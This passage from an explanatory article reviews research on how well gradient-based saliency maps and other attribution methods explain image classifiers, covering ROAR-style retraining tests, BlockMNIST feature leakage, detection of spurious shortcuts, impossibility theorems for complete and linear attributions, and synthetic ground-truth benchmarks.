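| Larger photographs (ImageNet-10) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

Three other architectures did little better. With 20% of the pixels, DiffROAR was about −5, 1 and 2 points after standard training and about 15 after adversarial training. The findings also held for gradients of the loss, so the general objections to score gradients don't explain them.

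The objections to ROAR do apply here, though. Comparing the top-ranked pixels with the bottom-ranked ones cancels the leak only if the leak is equally large for both sets. In Shah and colleagues' examples, the top-ranked pixels of robust networks trace recognisable shapes, such as a monkey's face. A new network could learn the class partly from the outline of the visible region, which would inflate the robust networks' scores. Filling the gaps with random noise instead of zeros made no difference on CIFAR-10, but noise may leave the outline visible too. Shah and colleagues also had to assume that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original, and they wrote that this makes a conclusive test difficult when the correct answer is unknown.

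### A digit and an uninformative block

For their other experiment, Shah and colleagues built a data set called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with diagonal lines and is unrelated to the class. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

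Networks trained on these images were right 99.99% of the time. To check that the networks relied on the digit, Shah and colleagues set every pixel in the other block to zero, and almost none of the predictions changed. A map of the pixels that decided the class should therefore mark only the digit.

The gradients of standard networks marked both blocks. This held for a fully connected network and a ResNet-18, for other pairs of digits, and for all ten digits. The gradients of adversarially trained networks were almost entirely on the digit.

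Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients marked the uninformative block because a digit could have appeared there. They called this feature leakage and tested it by training new networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradients of standard networks now marked the digit and left the other block mostly blank. The researchers also ruled out a lingering effect of the random starting weights, since the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

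The effect is easy to reproduce with ten numbers instead of an image. One of the first five numbers is +1 for the positive class or −1 for the negative class, and the others are 0. The sum of the first five classifies every example correctly, and its derivative with respect to each of them is 1, whichever one carries the signal. Shah and colleagues trained networks on these data and found that the gradients were equally large for all five inputs. They also proved a more general result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Under their assumptions, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient is equally large in every block where the signal can occur and zero in the others.

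Adversarial training penalises such a sum. If an attacker can change every input by 0.35, the signal drops from 1 to 0.65 and the other four inputs drop to −0.35 each, so the sum becomes −0.75 and the classifier misclassifies the example. A classifier that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 would still classify it correctly, and its gradient is non-zero only for the input with the signal. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained against attacks of this size had gradients of that kind.

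The gradient on the uninformative block is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because adding part of a digit there would change the score. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the maps reflect such hypothetical changes, but warn that a user would probably conclude that the square itself had influenced the decision. Birchfield's car pictures showed the same effect, since the map often peaked in the white square's corner when no square was there. The leakage also occurred with Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which all marked both blocks.

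This doesn't always happen. In the paired photographs of Yona and Greenfeld, the espresso could also appear in either position, but in their examples the plain gradient marked only the espresso. They had started from a network already trained on ImageNet, which may have depended less on position to recognise objects. BlockMNIST therefore shows that the assumption can fail badly in a very accurate network, but not how often it fails for photographs.

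### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

Developers often want a map to reveal a feature that nobody has thought of, such as a hospital tag on X-rays. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether maps can do this, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The researchers added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

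They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut. They took images that it had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. They called a network "spurious" if this happened in more than 85% of cases and "normal" if it happened in fewer than 10% for all three signals. They compared maps in three ways:

- For a known signal, they compared the spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with a map marking only the signal.
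- For an unknown signal, they compared the two networks' maps of an ordinary image. If these look alike, nothing warns the user.
- For false alarms, they compared the two networks' maps of an image containing the signal. If these look alike, a user could wrongly suspect the normal network.

Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation could detect the tag and the stripes when the user knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur. None of them reliably revealed an unknown signal, and they were prone to false alarms.

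The failure on ordinary images partly results from explaining one decision at a time. If an image has no tag, the tag didn't influence the decision, so an accurate explanation wouldn't show it. Feature leakage might even help, because it can mark a place where the tag usually appears.

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some had been told about possible spurious signals. Those who hadn't been told didn't detect the problem, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had, the only method that helped was one that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user supplies, such as stripes, and it helped only when the signal was visible. The participants saw SmoothGrad maps, not plain gradients, so the study is only indirect evidence about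 plain gradients.

The practical advice is to use a map to confirm a suspected signal, on images that contain it and for the class associated with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown signals.

### Methods that cannot beat a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that two popular mathematical guarantees of attribution methods, completeness and linearity, don't help a user predict how the output will respond to a change. They therefore don't make a method safer than plain gradients for that purpose. Completeness fixes what the attributions add up to. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used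 method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

In the theorem, a user sees only the attributions and has to decide between two possibilities, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. A user who ignores the attributions and answers "lowers" with probability q is right with probability q when the output falls and 1 − q when it rises, and these two probabilities add up to 1. By the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total for all models in the class.

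It relies on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question near the input with many different piecewise linear shapes further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

With a single feature, the reason is simple. Take 0 as the baseline and 1 as the input:

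| Function | Attribution | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1.5 at 0.75, then falls to 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Rises to 1 at 0.5, then stays there | 1 | 0 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in every row, although raising the feature slightly would raise the output in the first row, lower it in the second and leave it unchanged in the third. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a clinical study in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's outcome. The theorem shows that this inference is unreliable in general.

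The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient distinguishes all three rows, and Bilodeau and colleagues write that complete and linear methods are often less reliable than the gradient for questions like these. That advantage holds only for small changes, since a function's slope can change immediately after the point where one measures it.

The theorem also concerns worst-case functions, which training might rarely produce. But Bilodeau and colleagues report that the methods can fail on average too, both for random polynomials and in experiments on eight data sets.

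Their alternative is to define the question precisely and then run the model many times. To find out whether a feature affects a decision, one can try a range of values for it and record the outputs. This is close to what Klimasauskas did in 1991, but with more than two steps per input. It works well for one suspected feature, but it doesn't find shortcuts that nobody suspects, and trying all combinations of 150,000 pixels is impossible.

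Later impossibility results use different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of correlated features and assumes only that some equally good models rank them differently.

### Planted answers in 2025 and 2026

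Photographs have no known correct map to compare a sensitivity map with, because a network that recognises birds may use the sky as well as the bird. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore places coloured shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures, with different backgrounds for training and testing. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, so the network has little besides shape to rely on. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) describes two other benchmarks. XAI-TRIS has tiny synthetic images with exact masks and four tasks of increasing nonlinearity, and CLEVR-XAI has realistic 3D scenes with a mask for each question.

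Researchers who know how the images were made still can't be sure what the network learned. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that a known answer is trustworthy only with a handcrafted model, whose behaviour follows from weights the researchers chose. This is the strictest of these designs, although a handcrafted model may not behave much like a trained one.

Even when the deciding feature is known, how well plain gradients score depends on the definition of a correct answer. A gradient can give an input's sensitivity exactly and still be wrong about its contribution, as it was for b in the two-input classifier. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises earlier image benchmarks partly because they check where a map puts importance rather than how much it assigns.

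Birchfield's white square is a small test of this kind from 2026, and the plain gradient did well on the images that contained it. But a white square is easy to find, and according to *Feature salience*, visually obvious planted features, such as artificial lesions in medical images, can make explanation methods look better than they are.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a broader comparison without such a planted feature, in which plain gradients scored worse than SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on all eight measures. On one measure, where higher is better, plain gradients scored 0.556, Integrated Gradients up to 0.635, DeepLIFT 0.727 and SmoothGrad up to 0.789.
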